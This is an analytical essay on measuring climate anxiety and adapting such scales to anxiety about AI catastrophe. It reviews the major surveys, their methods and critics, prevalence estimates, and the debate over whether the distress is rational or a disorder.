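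Newer scales are better made but cover catastrophe only in part, at best. *The AI Stress and Anxiety Scale (AISAS)* started from 62 items, which its developers refined with expert ratings and tested on representative British samples of 301 and 324 adults. It has four factors: worries about jobs, stress from AI, worries about privacy, and concerns about existence and consciousness. The last combines two fears that Jo's classification separates, since a person may dread extinction without caring whether the machines are conscious. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) used language models to simulate people's answers while developing a 13-item AI anxiety scale. Its five subscales cover competence, jobs, adaptation, privacy and AI consciousness, but none covers catastrophe. The scale has not yet been tested in a conventional validation study.

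### Rewriting the Hogg scale for AI catastrophe

To adapt the Hogg scale to AI, researchers would first have to name the threat precisely in the instructions, for instance as AI killing or permanently disempowering humanity. Otherwise many people would think of their jobs. Naming the threat in every item as well would be safer. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* took this approach with climate change when adapting the scale for schoolchildren, with items such as "having a hard time sleeping because of climate change". The drawback is that people then have to judge why they are sleeping badly, which they may not know.

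| Subscale | Hogg item | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Affective symptoms | "Not being able to stop or control worrying" | Not being able to stop or control worrying about an AI catastrophe |
| Rumination | "Unable to stop thinking about future climate change and other global environmental problems" | Unable to stop thinking about a future AI catastrophe |
| Behavioural symptoms | "Difficulty sleeping" | Difficulty sleeping because of thoughts about an AI catastrophe |
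| Personal impact | "Feeling anxious about the impact of your personal behaviors on the earth" | Feeling anxious about how your own behaviour affects the risk of an AI catastrophe |

The first three items adapt easily, but some other items in their subscales would not. The rumination item about past climate events has no clear AI version because no AI catastrophe has happened.

The item on personal impact makes sense for an AI developer, and perhaps for someone who feels guilty about paying for a chatbot. Most people have no noticeable effect on the risk, so an answer of "not at all" could mean that they are calm, or that they are frightened but see nothing in their own behaviour to be anxious about. The subscale would have a floor effect that had little to do with how distressed people were.

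One solution is to keep only the item about responsibility to help, which fits the sense of not doing enough that many people have about climate change. But the subscale would then cover help a person fails to give rather than harm they cause. Another solution is to drop the subscale. *Measurement of Eco-Anxiety in the Chinese Context* provides a precedent. It built a new scale from the Hogg scale and found factors for bodily symptoms, emotional symptoms, rumination and behaviour, but none for personal impact. In the Polish study, however, personal impact had the strongest correlation with climate worry of any subscale (0.56, against 0.14 for behavioural symptoms). Without it, an AI total would give more weight to symptoms and would not be comparable with a Hogg total.

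### Tests the AI version would still need

Even good wording would leave most of the work undone. Before anyone used such a scale to count or compare people, researchers would need to:

1. Interview people who are distressed about AI catastrophe, to find out what the items miss. The Hogg scale has nothing on repeatedly looking up expert forecasts, for example, as the literature graduate did.
2. Ask a small group to explain their answers, to check that they are thinking about catastrophe and not about jobs or privacy.
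3. Give the items to a large sample, see which factors appear, and repeat the analysis in a second sample.
4. Measure reliability, including stability over a few weeks. Alarming AI news between the two dates could change the scores of people who had answered carefully both times.
5. Compare the scores with neuroticism, general anxiety and the AI Anxiety Scale, to make sure that the new scale measures something different.
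6. Include people whose distress disrupts their lives, and set any threshold for serious distress by comparison with clinical interviews. Larionow and colleagues proposed a threshold for the Hogg scale, but they borrowed it from the general anxiety test, so it would be a poor guide for AI.
7. Check that people of different ages and countries who are equally distressed get similar scores.
8. Give the AI and climate versions to the same people and estimate the latent correlation. If it were close to 1, both scales might be measuring a single tendency to be distressed by global threats, and a separate name for the AI version would risk another jangle fallacy. The shared wording would push the correlation up, so a low figure would be more informative than a high one.

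## How many young people have climate anxiety

Most discussions of this question start from one survey, which also produced the 59% figure that Tveit and Valdez described as "extreme concern". *Climate anxiety in children and young people and their beliefs about government* (Hickman, Marks and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25, with 1,000 each from Australia, Brazil, Finland, France, India, Nigeria, the Philippines, Portugal, the UK and the US. The survey is good evidence that many young people worry about the climate, but much weaker evidence of how many have climate anxiety that disrupts their lives.

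### The ten-country survey

The polling company Kantar recruited the participants in May and June 2021 from online panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys for points. It filled quotas for age, gender and region, and the researchers weighted the answers to bring each sample closer to its country's population. The invitation gave the survey's length but not its topic, so it should not have attracted mainly people who care about the climate, though people could still leave once they saw the questions. Of the 15,543 people who started, 10,000 (64%) finished, although the paper gives the rate as 68%. Quality checks removed some of the others for answering too fast or trying to take part more than once, so it is unclear how many left because of the subject.

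Eleven consultants wrote the questions, drawing on psychology, psychiatry, human rights law and young people's experience of climate anxiety. Seventeen young people then tried them out. *Poll Questions*, by Hickman, Marks and colleagues, gives the exact wording.

| Question or statement | Answers offered | Result across the ten countries |
|---|---|---|
| "I am worried that climate change threatens people and the planet" | Five steps, from "not worried" to "extremely" | 59% very or extremely worried, 84% at least moderately |
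| "Does climate change make you feel any of the following?" | Yes or no to each of 14 emotions | 67% afraid, 62% anxious, 31% optimistic, 29% indifferent |
| "My feelings about climate change negatively affect my daily life" | Yes or no | More than 45% yes |
| "Does climate change make you think any of the following?" | Yes or no to each of seven thoughts | 75% "The future is frightening", 56% "Humanity is doomed" |

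People could also choose "prefer not to say" for any of these. Other questions covered governments and whether people felt ignored when they talked about the climate.

The worry item is about a threat to people and the planet, so a student who considers climate change very serious could answer "very" and still go weeks without thinking about it. The statement about daily life lists eating, concentrating, work, school, sleeping, spending time in nature, playing, having fun and relationships, and an effect on any one of them is enough for a yes. Someone who enjoys the beach a little less therefore counts the same as someone who has stopped going to school. A yes to the item on whether climate change makes people *think* that humanity is doomed could mean a settled belief or a passing thought after a bad news report.

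The answers varied widely between countries. Agreement that the future is frightening ranged from 56% in Finland to more than 90% in the Philippines.

| Country | Very or extremely worried | Daily life affected | "Humanity is doomed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 84% | 74% | 73% |
| India | 68% | 74% | 74% |
| Portugal | 65% | 37% | 62% |
| Nigeria | 51% | 66% | 42% |
| UK | 49% | 28% | 51% |
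| US | 46% | 26% | 46% |

Hickman and colleagues observe that worry and effects on daily life tended to be greater in poorer countries and in those that climate change had hit harder. Among the richer countries, worry was greatest in Portugal, which had suffered severe wildfires since 2017. But worry and effects on daily life did not always go together. Nigerians were less worried than the Portuguese but far more likely to say that their feelings affected their daily lives.

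One possible reason is that people who live with floods or droughts find it hard to separate their feelings about climate change from the damage itself. In one of the studies that Rodney-Wolf and colleagues reviewed, Goldberg and colleagues surveyed 1,200 adolescents in Bangladesh after the 2023 flood season. In Barisal, where flooding is worse, 98% agreed that their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, compared with 67% in the capital, Dhaka. A teenager whose school is flooded could easily agree with that statement without being especially anxious.

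### Objections to the method and the authors' replies

Hickman and colleagues discuss most of the methodological objections in their own paper. One is that yes/no questions encourage people to say yes whatever the question. They reply that simple answers help people who are not used to graded scales, that offering a third option reduces the problem, and that people agreed more often with negative statements than with positive or neutral ones.

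The third option, "prefer not to say", is a weak safeguard because it lets people decline to answer but gives them no middle position, and only about 2% chose it for most of the emotions. The answers to "indifferent" are better evidence. Only 29% said yes to it, so at most 29% of the sample, and probably far fewer, said yes to everything. Even a small group would affect the results, though. If 10% of the sample said yes to everything, the share of everyone else reporting an effect on daily life would be about 39%, compared with 45% for the whole sample.

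Acquiescence may also have been stronger in some countries than others. In the Philippines, 90% said climate change made them feel afraid and 48% said it made them feel indifferent, so at least 38% must have said both. Some may have had mixed feelings or misunderstood "indifferent", but this much overlap is a reason to treat the very high Filipino figures with caution.

Another objection is that the survey did not use a standard scale. Hickman and colleagues reply that no suitable one existed. This is convincing for the questions about governments, but less so for climate anxiety, because Susan Clayton, a co-author of the survey, had helped create the Climate Anxiety Scale the year before. If the survey had included even a few items from that scale, later researchers could have compared the results with their own.

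The survey also did not measure how severe the distress was. Hickman and colleagues accept this, and say they wanted to find out whether certain feelings and thoughts were present in different countries rather than how strong they were. Nor, they acknowledge, can they tell whether climate anxiety was harming mental health, because they did not measure it. They add that a belief such as "humanity is doomed" points to strong emotion, but a person can hold a bleak view of the future fairly calmly.

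Their list of limitations does not mention that they asked only about climate change. Someone asked only about climate change may report strong feelings about it and still worry more about money or exams. Rodney-Wolf and colleagues describe a study by Finnegan of 512 British students aged 16 to 18, in which 68% were at least quite anxious and worried about climate change. When Finnegan asked an open question about how they felt about the future, 30% said hopeful, 15% scared and 13% worried. Oom Gago interviewed experts in Australia and New Zealand for *A Conceptual and Psychometric Examination of Climate Anxiety* (2026), and those who treat patients said that climate anxiety tended to emerge during therapy as one concern among many and was rarely the main one.

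Equal samples also gave Finland as much influence on the overall figures as India, which has well over 200 times as many people. Hickman and colleagues warn that the totals do not represent the world, and argue that they are, if anything, too low, because distress was greater in the more populous countries. Weighting the ten countries by population would indeed raise the share reporting an effect on daily life from 45% to roughly 60%. Most of that increase would come from India, however, where an online panel represents the whole population poorly. Hickman and colleagues acknowledge that participants needed internet access and, in some cases, English.

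### Funding and the political critics

The campaign group Avaaz paid for the survey and arranged for Kantar to collect the data. Hickman and colleagues state that Avaaz had no part in analysing the results, interpreting them or writing the paper. Their statement doesn't mention the design of the questions, which matters most for a survey like this one, although they credit the questions to the eleven consultants.

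In *Behind the rise of climate anxiety in children and young people*, Weinkle focuses on the survey's connection to Avaaz, pointing out that the group organises mass campaigns and supported a court case in which six young Portuguese people claimed that government inaction on climate change violated their human rights. The survey's conclusions, which blame governments for part of young people's distress, would be useful in such a campaign. This is a good reason to examine the questions closely, but it does not show that anyone answered them falsely. Weinkle does not dispute the sampling or the wording.

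Other political critics dispute the causes of climate anxiety rather than the survey. The Spectator Australia's *Replacing science with scaremongering* (2025), by two staff members of the Institute of Public Affairs, an Australian think tank, blames alarmist messages in schools for an "explosion" of climate anxiety. It cites a 2022 study in which living through a flood did not predict climate anxiety. Weinkle also thinks political campaigning is a more likely cause of young people's "rampant angst" than extreme weather.

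The political and methodological critics therefore make nearly opposite claims. Weinkle and the Spectator's writers accept that distress is widespread and blame activists for it, whereas the problems with the questions suggest that severe distress may be less common than the headlines imply. If so, there is less distress that alarmist messages could have caused.

### A larger American survey

Several of the same researchers later repeated much of the survey in the US with better questions. *Climate emotions, thoughts, and plans among US adolescents and young adults* (Lewandowski, Clayton et al., 2024) surveyed 15,793 people aged 16 to 25 between July and November 2023. The researchers aimed for at least 400 people in each state or group of small states, and again did not mention the topic in the invitation. They replaced most of the yes/no items with graded scales and excluded people who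 failed an attention check, gave the same answer to every item in a list or contradicted themselves. Only 14% of those who started dropped out. The Avaaz Foundation paid for this survey too, but the researchers report that the foundation had no role in the design.

The graded questions produced higher figures than the earlier yes/no questions, which suggests that the yes/no format had not greatly inflated the results. In 2023, 38% said that their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives at least moderately, whereas 26% of the Americans in the 2021 survey had answered yes. The share who thought that humanity was doomed rose from 46% to 63%.

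The change of format cannot explain the whole increase, because the share who were very or extremely worried also rose, from 46% to 58%, and both surveys measured worry on a five-point scale with similar wording. Young Americans may have become more worried in those two years, or the second survey may have reached a more worried group, since it used a different panel provider and neither sample was fully representative. The comparison makes it less likely that acquiescence alone produced the 2021 figures, at least in the US. It does not show how serious the effects were, because respondents judged for themselves what "moderately" meant.

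In the survey, people who reported more kinds of severe weather in their area in the past year were more distressed, whichever party they supported. This is evidence against the claim that experience has little to do with climate anxiety, but it isn't decisive, because anxious people may be more likely to notice a heatwave or remember a smoky week.

### Why the estimates run from 18% to 90%

The figures in Rodney-Wolf and colleagues' review range from 18% to 90%, but they include measures of climate anxiety, worry, concern and distress. The lowest is the share of young adults in Tanzania who were at least moderately distressed, and the highest is the share of 200 Brazilian students who agreed that they were worried.

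Estimates of climate anxiety range from 21% to 68.5%, and the studies used different thresholds. Some counted everyone who said yes to a single question, while others counted everyone who felt at least "moderately" anxious. An Australian study counted people aged 18 to 24 who had symptoms at least "sometimes" and found a rate of 24%. A Canadian study used a short version of the same scale, counted everyone who had symptoms at least "rarely", and found a rate of 49%. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference between the groups, but the lower threshold would have raised the figure in any sample.

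Survey results can also differ within one country. *Canadian adolescents' perceptions of how climate change is impacting their mental health* reports that 36% of its participants felt that climate change was affecting their mental health, and contrasts this with almost 78% in a separate Canadian survey of people aged 16 to 25.

Questions about specific problems produce much lower figures. In another study in the review, Turcotte-Tremblay and colleagues surveyed 45,362 Canadian high school students in 2022. Nine per cent said that anxiety about climate change gave them trouble sleeping at least sometimes, and 6% said it gave them trouble working. These are probably the most useful figures in the review for anyone planning support in a rich country, because they come from a very large sample and count particular problems at a stated frequency. They miss students whose anxiety causes other problems,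 for example with friends. Like nearly all the studies in the review, this one also relies on self-reports, so it cannot show how many students a clinician would want to treat.

The gap between worry and stronger feelings also appears within a single sample. In *Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population*, 91% of participants agreed that they were worried about the effects of climate change. When rating their emotions, they scored "concerned" highest and "scared" and "depressed" lowest.

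### An average score and a strict threshold

*Assessing the Presence of Eco-Anxiety in the General Population* (Gallè, Valeriani and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 studies with more than 65,000 participants, from adolescents to older adults. Because the studies used scales with different ranges, the researchers converted every average to a 0–100 scale with the formula 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum). The pooled average was 34.8 in the paper's summary and 34.2 in its main text, which they call a moderate level of eco-anxiety. This is an average score across age groups, so it doesn't show how many young people have climate anxiety.

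An average score of 34.8 out of 100 does not mean that 35% of people have eco-anxiety. The average would be about the same if everyone scored 35, or if 35 people in every 100 had the highest possible score and the rest scored zero. On the Climate Anxiety Scale, 34.8 corresponds to an average answer of about 2.4 out of 5, between "rarely" and "sometimes". The figure is also doubtful. Gallè and colleagues report averages of about 40 for studies that used that scale or its variants, 46 for the Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale and 51 for a third questionnaire, and it is hard to see how the average for all the studies could be lower than all three.

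Oom Gago estimated that about one in 20 New Zealand adults has climate anxiety. The sample was 429 adults, recruited in July and August 2025 to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and region. They answered a version of the Hogg scale that mentions only climate change, and Oom Gago counted those whose average answer was above 1.5 on the scale from 0 to 3. About 22 people, or 5.2%, met that threshold, with an uncertainty range of 3.4% to 7.8%. Only 0.5% scored above 2.5, which Oom Gago describes as nearly daily climate anxiety.

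The threshold of 1.5 is the midpoint of the scale, used because nobody has established a clinical threshold for this questionnaire. It is also high. Suppose someone gives the highest answer, 3, to all four items on anxious feelings and 2 to all three on rumination, but sleeps and socialises normally and feels no anxiety about their own impact on the climate. Most people would say that this person has climate anxiety, but their total is 18 and they would need 20 to count.

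The New Zealand figure of one in 20 is for adults of all ages, and climate anxiety was more common among younger adults. In Australia, Patrick and colleagues found climate anxiety in 9.4% of adults (as reported by Oom Gago) and in 24% of those aged 18 to 24 (as reported by Rodney-Wolf and colleagues). The rate among young New Zealanders is therefore probably higher than one in 20, even by Oom Gago's strict standard.

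### One imagined sample

Suppose that a school has 100 students who fall into six groups. The numbers are invented.

| Students | Climate worry | Daily life affected | Bad sleep because of it | Score on a symptom scale (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | A little or none | No | Never | 0 |
| 20 | Moderate | No | Never | 5 |
| 30 | Very worried | No | Never | 10 |
| 20 | Very worried | Yes, now and then | Rarely | 25 |
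| 7 | Extremely worried | Yes | Sometimes | 45 |
| 3 | Extremely worried | Yes | Often | 70 |

Counting every student who is at least moderately worried gives 80%, and counting only those who are very or extremely worried gives 60%. The yes/no question about daily life gives 30%. Ten per cent sleep badly at least sometimes. Only 3% score above 50, the midpoint of the symptom scale, but lowering the threshold to 40 would raise that figure to 10%. The average of about 14 is a score on that scale, not a percentage of students.

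All of these results are correct. A teacher deciding whether to discuss climate change in class might want the 60% figure, because it shows how many students have strong views about the subject. A school counsellor deciding how many appointments to set aside needs the figures for the last two groups, and would be badly misled by a headline saying that 80% of students have climate anxiety.

### What a poll about AI would have to ask

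Polls about AI raise the same problems, and they also have to separate fear of catastrophe from other fears about AI. KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026), an article that the therapy company Thriveworks wrote and the Seattle television station published in September, reports that one in four Americans are anxious about AI. It lists job security, privacy, climate change and "existential dread" among the fears behind AI anxiety. The one in four could therefore include a translator who is losing work, someone concerned mainly about the electricity data centres use, and someone who expects human extinction. Thriveworks also has a commercial interest in a high number. Like Avaaz's funding, this is a reason to look closely at the survey question, but it does not make the result wrong.

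The figure is therefore an estimate of AI anxiety in the broad sense, and distress about AI doom could account for any share of it. People can also feel anxious about AI without losing sleep over it. The 2023 poll of American voters on extinction risk asked about catastrophe but not about feelings. Even together, the two polls do not show how many people are frightened of extinction, or how many are frightened enough for it to disrupt their lives.

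An AI version of the 2021 climate survey's statement about daily life would not show how many people are anxious about AI catastrophe. An illustrator who has lost clients to image generators could truthfully agree that feelings about AI affect daily life, just as a teenager in Bangladesh displaced by flooding could agree about the climate. A better survey would ask separately about fear of losing work and fear of catastrophe, and how often each had interfered with sleep, study or work in the past two weeks.

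Careless answers would be a bigger problem for such a survey than for climate surveys if AI doom distress is rare. Suppose that it disrupts the lives of 1% of people, and that 3% of everyone else say yes because they misread the question or agree out of habit. In a poll of 1,000 people, about 40 would say yes, but only ten of them would have the problem. The poll's estimate would be four times the true rate, and most of what researchers learned about the 40 would describe people who were not distressed. Researchers could avoid this by interviewing everyone who said yes, which would be affordable with 40 people, and asking what they were afraid of and what it had stopped them from doing.

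## Whether climate anxiety is rational and useful

Even an accurate survey of how many people have climate anxiety might not show how many need treatment. Many psychologists argue that climate anxiety is a rational response to a real danger, so doctors should not treat it as an illness. But calling an emotion rational can mean that it is fitting, proportionate or useful, and climate anxiety could be one of these without being all three.

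### Fitting, proportionate and useful

An emotion is fitting if it represents its object correctly. Fear of a rockfall, for example, is fitting because rockfalls are dangerous. An emotion is proportionate if its strength matches how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. It is useful if it helps the person who has it or others.

An emotion can be fitting and still harm the person who has it, or disproportionate and still be useful. A climber on a narrow ledge is right to fear falling, but she is more likely to fall if fear makes her legs shake. A man who greatly overestimates the risk of a house fire may buy the smoke alarm that later saves his family.

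Defenders of climate anxiety often make these claims together. Verplanken and Roy (2013), in *My Worries Are Rational, Climate Change Is Not*, concluded that habitual worry about the environment is "a constructive and adaptive response to a serious problem", which is a claim about usefulness and about fit. Written out in steps, the usual argument is:

1. The threat of climate change is real.
2. The intensity of climate anxiety matches the threat.
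3. Anxiety prompts people to find out more and solve problems.
4. Therefore, doctors should not treat climate anxiety as a disorder.

### Whether the fear matches the threat

The more careful critics of climate anxiety accept that climate change is real and dangerous, but argue that much of the anxiety is out of proportion.

In Slow Boring's *People need to hear the good news about climate change* (2022), the American journalist Matthew Yglesias calls climate change a very serious problem but thinks that many anxious people expect something worse than scientists do. He thinks they mistake warnings, which describe something terrible that might happen, for predictions, which describe what will probably happen. For example, researchers often study a scenario called RCP 8.5, in which greenhouse gas emissions keep growing unchecked. Journalists report the results as a warning, and readers understandably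 take them as a prediction.

The worst case at the time was 4.4°C of warming. The International Energy Agency projected about 2.2°C, and the United Nations calculated 2.7°C if countries kept their Paris Agreement promises. Both figures are closer to the international target of 1.5°C than to the worst case. Yglesias adds that people despair because they assume that missing the target means getting the worst case, even though every tenth of a degree makes a difference.

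This is a strong argument against the belief that climate change has doomed humanity, a thought that 56% of the young people in the ten-country survey reported. It is weaker against someone who expects and fears two or three degrees of warming, since Yglesias agrees that this would be bad. A global average is also a poor measure of the danger to one person. A teenager in Bangladesh whose school floods every year has more to fear than a teenager in Finland.

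Some climate anxiety is clearly excessive, such as panic based on a mistaken forecast, and some people are clearly not anxious enough. Between these cases, the claim that climate anxiety is proportionate is hard to prove or refute, because no formula converts degrees of warming into a correct amount of fear.

### Practical anxiety

*Eco-anxiety* (Kurth and Pihkala, 2022) gives the most careful defence of the claim that anxiety is useful. It argues that the term "eco-anxiety" covers several kinds of anxiety. Existential eco-anxiety is about the enormity of the threat, which one person quoted in the paper said "shakes your entire foundation". Social eco-anxiety is about what other people will think, such as the worry that talking about the climate will sound preachy. Practical eco-anxiety is about what to do.

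Practical anxiety leads a person facing an uncertain threat to seek information and reconsider what to do. Kurth and Pihkala give the example of someone whose mother needs medical care but has long said she does not want to live in a care home. The person's unease alerts them to how difficult the decision is and makes them look for information and think harder, because they want to get the decision right and not merely to stop feeling uneasy.

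Experiments on anxiety in general support this account. Kurth and Pihkala describe several in which people read news stories that challenged their opinions on subjects such as immigration. Readers who became anxious looked for more information, and did so more open-mindedly, than readers who became angry, who mostly turned to sources likely to agree with them. Other experiments suggest that anxiety has to be unpleasant to motivate people. It motivated them less when they had taken anti-anxiety drugs or when researchers had misled them into blaming their unease on caffeine.

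The evidence about the environment is less convincing. One study compared people who denied climate change with people who doubted it. The doubters worried more and were more supportive of environmental policies. Kurth and Pihkala take this as a sign that uncertainty produces anxiety and anxiety produces engagement. But the doubters were unsure whether climate change was real, whereas practical anxiety is about how to respond. They probably also differed from the deniers in other ways, such as politics.

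In another study, people looked at advertisements about the dangers of electronic waste. Those who felt more anxious said the advertisement had made them think more, and they agreed more with its message. A statistical model showed that the data were consistent with anxiety causing the thinking and the thinking causing the agreement, but people who already cared about waste may simply have scored higher on all three. Whether anxiety also changes what people do is a separate question.

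Kurth and Pihkala accept that eco-anxiety can also lead to burnout, hopelessness or avoidance. But they argue that severe cases are unusual and that people can learn to manage the feeling, for example by thinking of it as a source of motivation, a technique that has helped people taking exams. They describe their conclusion as cautious optimism.

Even if practical anxiety is useful, much of the distress that worries clinicians is of another kind. The Climate Anxiety Scale includes items on crying and poor concentration, which are not signs that someone is weighing up a decision. The argument for leaving climate anxiety untreated therefore risks conflating two kinds of anxiety. The anxiety that keeps people awake may be mostly existential, rather than the practical kind that helps them solve problems.

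Kurth and Pihkala also claim that practical eco-anxiety can be admirable, apart from any good it does. They think it reflects well on a person's character because someone who is anxious about the climate, such as the campaigner Greta Thunberg, cares about the right things. But a nurse who works calmly after a flood may care just as much. The concern is admirable in both cases, and anxiety is only one way of showing it.

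### What the studies of mental health found

Some critics have suggested that people who constantly worry about the environment are mentally unwell. Verplanken and Roy tested this in 2012 with an online survey of 132 people, mostly students. They measured habitual worry by asking whether worrying about the environment was something "I start doing before I realize it", among other statements, and used a standard questionnaire to measure pathological worry, the excessive and overwhelming worry typical of generalised anxiety disorder. The correlation between the two was −0.05, so habitual worriers about the environment were no more likely than others to be pathological worriers. They did tend to behave in more environmentally friendly ways (a correlation of 0.37).

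Verplanken and Roy overstated their findings when they concluded that the worriers were "lacking in any psychopathology". With so few participants, the true correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.23 to 0.13. Even if it were zero, some of the worriers could still have been ill.

In two of the three studies in *On the nature of eco-anxiety* (2020), Verplanken, Marks and Dobromir found a correlation between pathological worry and worry about global warming. The correlation was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for worries about personal problems and either the world economy or the coronavirus. This suggests that pathological worriers worry more about the climate largely because they worry more about everything. The paper concludes that worry about global warming is constructive for many people but part of a wider psychological problem for some.

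Kurth and Pihkala object that the paper's measure of eco-anxiety combined seven feelings, including guilt and shame. Guilt could therefore explain some of the link with environmentally friendly behaviour that the paper attributes to anxiety.

Both papers were mainly about worry. Two reviews published in 2026 found that anxiety is more closely associated with poor mental health than worry is. Rana and colleagues' meta-analysis, published in May, combined studies of young adults. *The psychosocial impact of climate change* (Leiva-Bianchi, Ahumada-Méndez and colleagues, July 2026) is an umbrella review, or a review of existing reviews. It covers nine reviews and includes eight new meta-analyses of studies from the three best. The table gives the anxiety and worry results most directly relevant to mental health.

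| Correlation | Source | Studies | Average | Likely range in similar populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-anxiety and depression | Rana and colleagues | 21 | 0.29 | −0.06 to 0.57 |
| Eco-anxiety and general anxiety | Rana and colleagues | 33 | 0.34 | 0.06 to 0.57 |
| Climate anxiety and depression | Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues | 6 | 0.37 | 0.14 to 0.61 |
| Climate anxiety and stress | Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues | 6 | 0.35 | −0.01 to 0.71 |
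| Climate worry and depression | Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues | 8 | 0.22 | −0.21 to 0.64 |
| Climate worry and general anxiety | Leiva-Bianchi and colleagues | 6 | 0.20 | −0.21 to 0.61 |

Rana and colleagues found that, on average, eco-anxiety shares only about 8% of its variation with depression and 12% with general anxiety. Many people with high eco-anxiety are therefore not depressed.

The last column shows where the true correlation would probably fall in 95% of similar populations. The ranges are wide because the results varied so much between studies. In each meta-analysis, more than 90% of this variation came from real differences between the studies, such as who took part and which questions they answered, rather than chance. The averages may therefore describe no particular group well. People who worry about the climate may be much more depressed than others in one population but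 no more depressed in another.

Both of Rana and colleagues' averages may also be too high. For depression, small studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished. When the researchers estimated eight missing results and added them, the average fell from 0.29 to 0.18. For general anxiety, some of the correlation may come from asking people nearly the same questions twice. Where a study used the Hogg Eco-Anxiety Scale, the researchers took only its score for affective symptoms, and half of those items come from a test of general anxiety.

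### Why the correlations do not show a cause

Climate anxiety might cause depression, for instance by keeping people awake. Depression might also cause climate anxiety, because depressed people tend to see the future as bleak. One reader commented under Yglesias's article that "depression encourages people to hyperbolize climate doom". Or both might result from something else, such as losing a home in a flood.

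Another possible shared cause is neuroticism, which correlated at 0.36 with climate anxiety in Hempel and colleagues' survey. If neuroticism correlated at 0.6 with depression (an invented figure), and climate anxiety and depression had no other connection, the two would still correlate at 0.36 × 0.6, or about 0.22. That is three-quarters of the average that Rana and colleagues found. A sizeable correlation can therefore appear when neither condition affects the other.

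Longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, can help identify causes because causes come before their effects. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes two. In New Zealand, people who were more concerned about climate change had a larger increase in psychological distress over the following year than their earlier distress would have predicted. Survey data from 11 European countries also linked worry about climate change to a higher risk of anxiety.

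The New Zealand result is some evidence that climate concern can harm mental health, because it is hard to explain by concerned people already being more distressed. But neuroticism could make someone concerned about the climate this year and more distressed next year. Both studies also measured concern or worry, not climate anxiety. A better study would measure climate anxiety and depression several times and check whether a rise in either is followed by a rise in the other within the same person.

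Whether depression causes climate anxiety or results from it would affect treatment. If a patient's depression is causing the climate anxiety, treating the depression should relieve both. But if the anxiety is causing the depression, treating only the depression leaves its cause in place. In either case, the patient could be right about the danger.

### Whether to call climate anxiety an illness

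Rana and colleagues argue that the modest correlations count against treating eco-anxiety as an illness. The correlations do suggest that eco-anxiety differs from general anxiety, but a condition can differ from general anxiety and still be an illness, as a severe phobia is.

The argument set out in steps has a similar gap. Even if climate anxiety is fitting, proportionate and sometimes useful, it could still be a disorder in some cases. Grief is a fitting response to a death, and deep grief is often proportionate. Yet Comtesse and colleagues report that about one in ten bereaved people develop prolonged grief disorder, a pathological form of grief that interferes with daily life for a long time. The diagnosis does not imply that the person was wrong to mourn. A false belief is also not enough to make someone ill. A person who expects climate change to end civilisation by 2040, but who sleeps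 and works normally, may just be misinformed. A diagnosis depends on how severe and lasting the distress is, whether the person can control it and what it stops them from doing.

Yglesias writes that depression and anxiety "are mental health problems, not political diagnoses". The article responds to a New York Times report on climate anxiety, which included an 18-year-old student whose panic attacks were so severe that she sometimes could not get out of bed. Someone in that state cannot do much about the climate, so Yglesias thinks that recovery would be better for such people and for the planet, and that they should either do more about the climate or decide that other things matter more to them. This evidence is weakened by the fact that the newspaper found its cases through therapy, since people whose anxiety led them to join a campaign or retrain as an engineer may never have seen a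 therapist.

Others reply that calling the distress an illness silences a justified complaint. PsyPost's *Psychologists say climate anxiety is a form of pre-traumatic stress* quotes the writer Britt Wray, who does not want to "pathologise this moral emotion" because it comes from an accurate understanding of the crisis. An article from Harvard's Salata Institute objects that a diagnosis turns young people's shared experience into individual suffering. For example, if fumes from a factory frightened its neighbours and a doctor diagnosed them all with an anxiety disorder, the owner could say that the problem was their anxiety rather than the fumes.

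This is a good reason to be careful with the label, but not to deny anyone help. A doctor can treat one neighbour's panic attacks and also tell the council that the fumes are dangerous. The Salata Institute article compares climate anxiety with grief and says that therapy may help people whose distress is causing problems, whether or not it counts as a disorder.

Refusing to label climate anxiety a mental health problem also has drawbacks. The psychologist who wrote the PsyPost article fears that, without official recognition, people will dismiss sufferers as "snowflakes". *Climate anxiety is not a mental health problem*, a 2023 article, accepts the claim in its title but argues for treating climate anxiety as one anyway, because not doing so has unintended consequences. *Climate Change Worry in Italian Young Adults*, however, warns that using "anxiety" for ordinary worry about the climate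 may trivialise a term that also describes serious illness.

Some of this disagreement is about the word "treat", which can mean classifying something as a disorder or helping someone who has it. Clayton (2020), in *Climate anxiety*, recommends spending more time in nature and joining efforts to limit climate change. Neither kind of help is medical or requires a diagnosis, although the student who could not get out of bed would probably have needed other help first.

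### Two people who fear an AI catastrophe

Suppose Anna thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity in her lifetime, and Ben thinks the chance is 70%. Both are often frightened. The argument about climate anxiety can apply to them, but its steps depend on different things.

| Step | Does it depend on the probability? | Does it depend on what the person can do? |
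|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | Only on whether the risk is more than negligible | No |
| The intensity matches the threat | Yes | Very little |
| Anxiety prompts problem-solving | Only partly | Yes |
| It should not be treated as a disorder | No | Only indirectly |

Whether their fear is fitting depends on how dangerous AI actually is, and experts disagree about that far more than they do about climate change. If the real risk is 5%, both Anna and Ben have something to fear, since few people would go calmly into an operation with a 5% chance of killing them. If the real risk is close to zero, neither fear is fitting, although both may be reasonable given what Anna and Ben have read.

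Whether fear is proportionate depends much more on the estimated probability. Ben's estimate is 14 times Anna's, but he cannot be 14 times as frightened, and nobody's fear can grow in line with eight billion deaths. If fear had to scale with the death toll, even a 0.1% chance of extinction would justify constant terror. We can say only that Ben has reason to be more frightened than Anna. If the real risk is 5%, his fear may be proportionate to his estimate but not to the danger. A more accurate estimate might calm him, but it would not help Anna, because hers is already right.

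The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI gave no probability, so in Yglesias's terms it was a warning rather than a prediction. If Ben's 70% comes from reading it as a prediction, he has made the mistake Yglesias describes. But Yglesias could correct climate pessimists by pointing to official projections that roughly agreed with one another, and Ben has no such projections to consult about AI.

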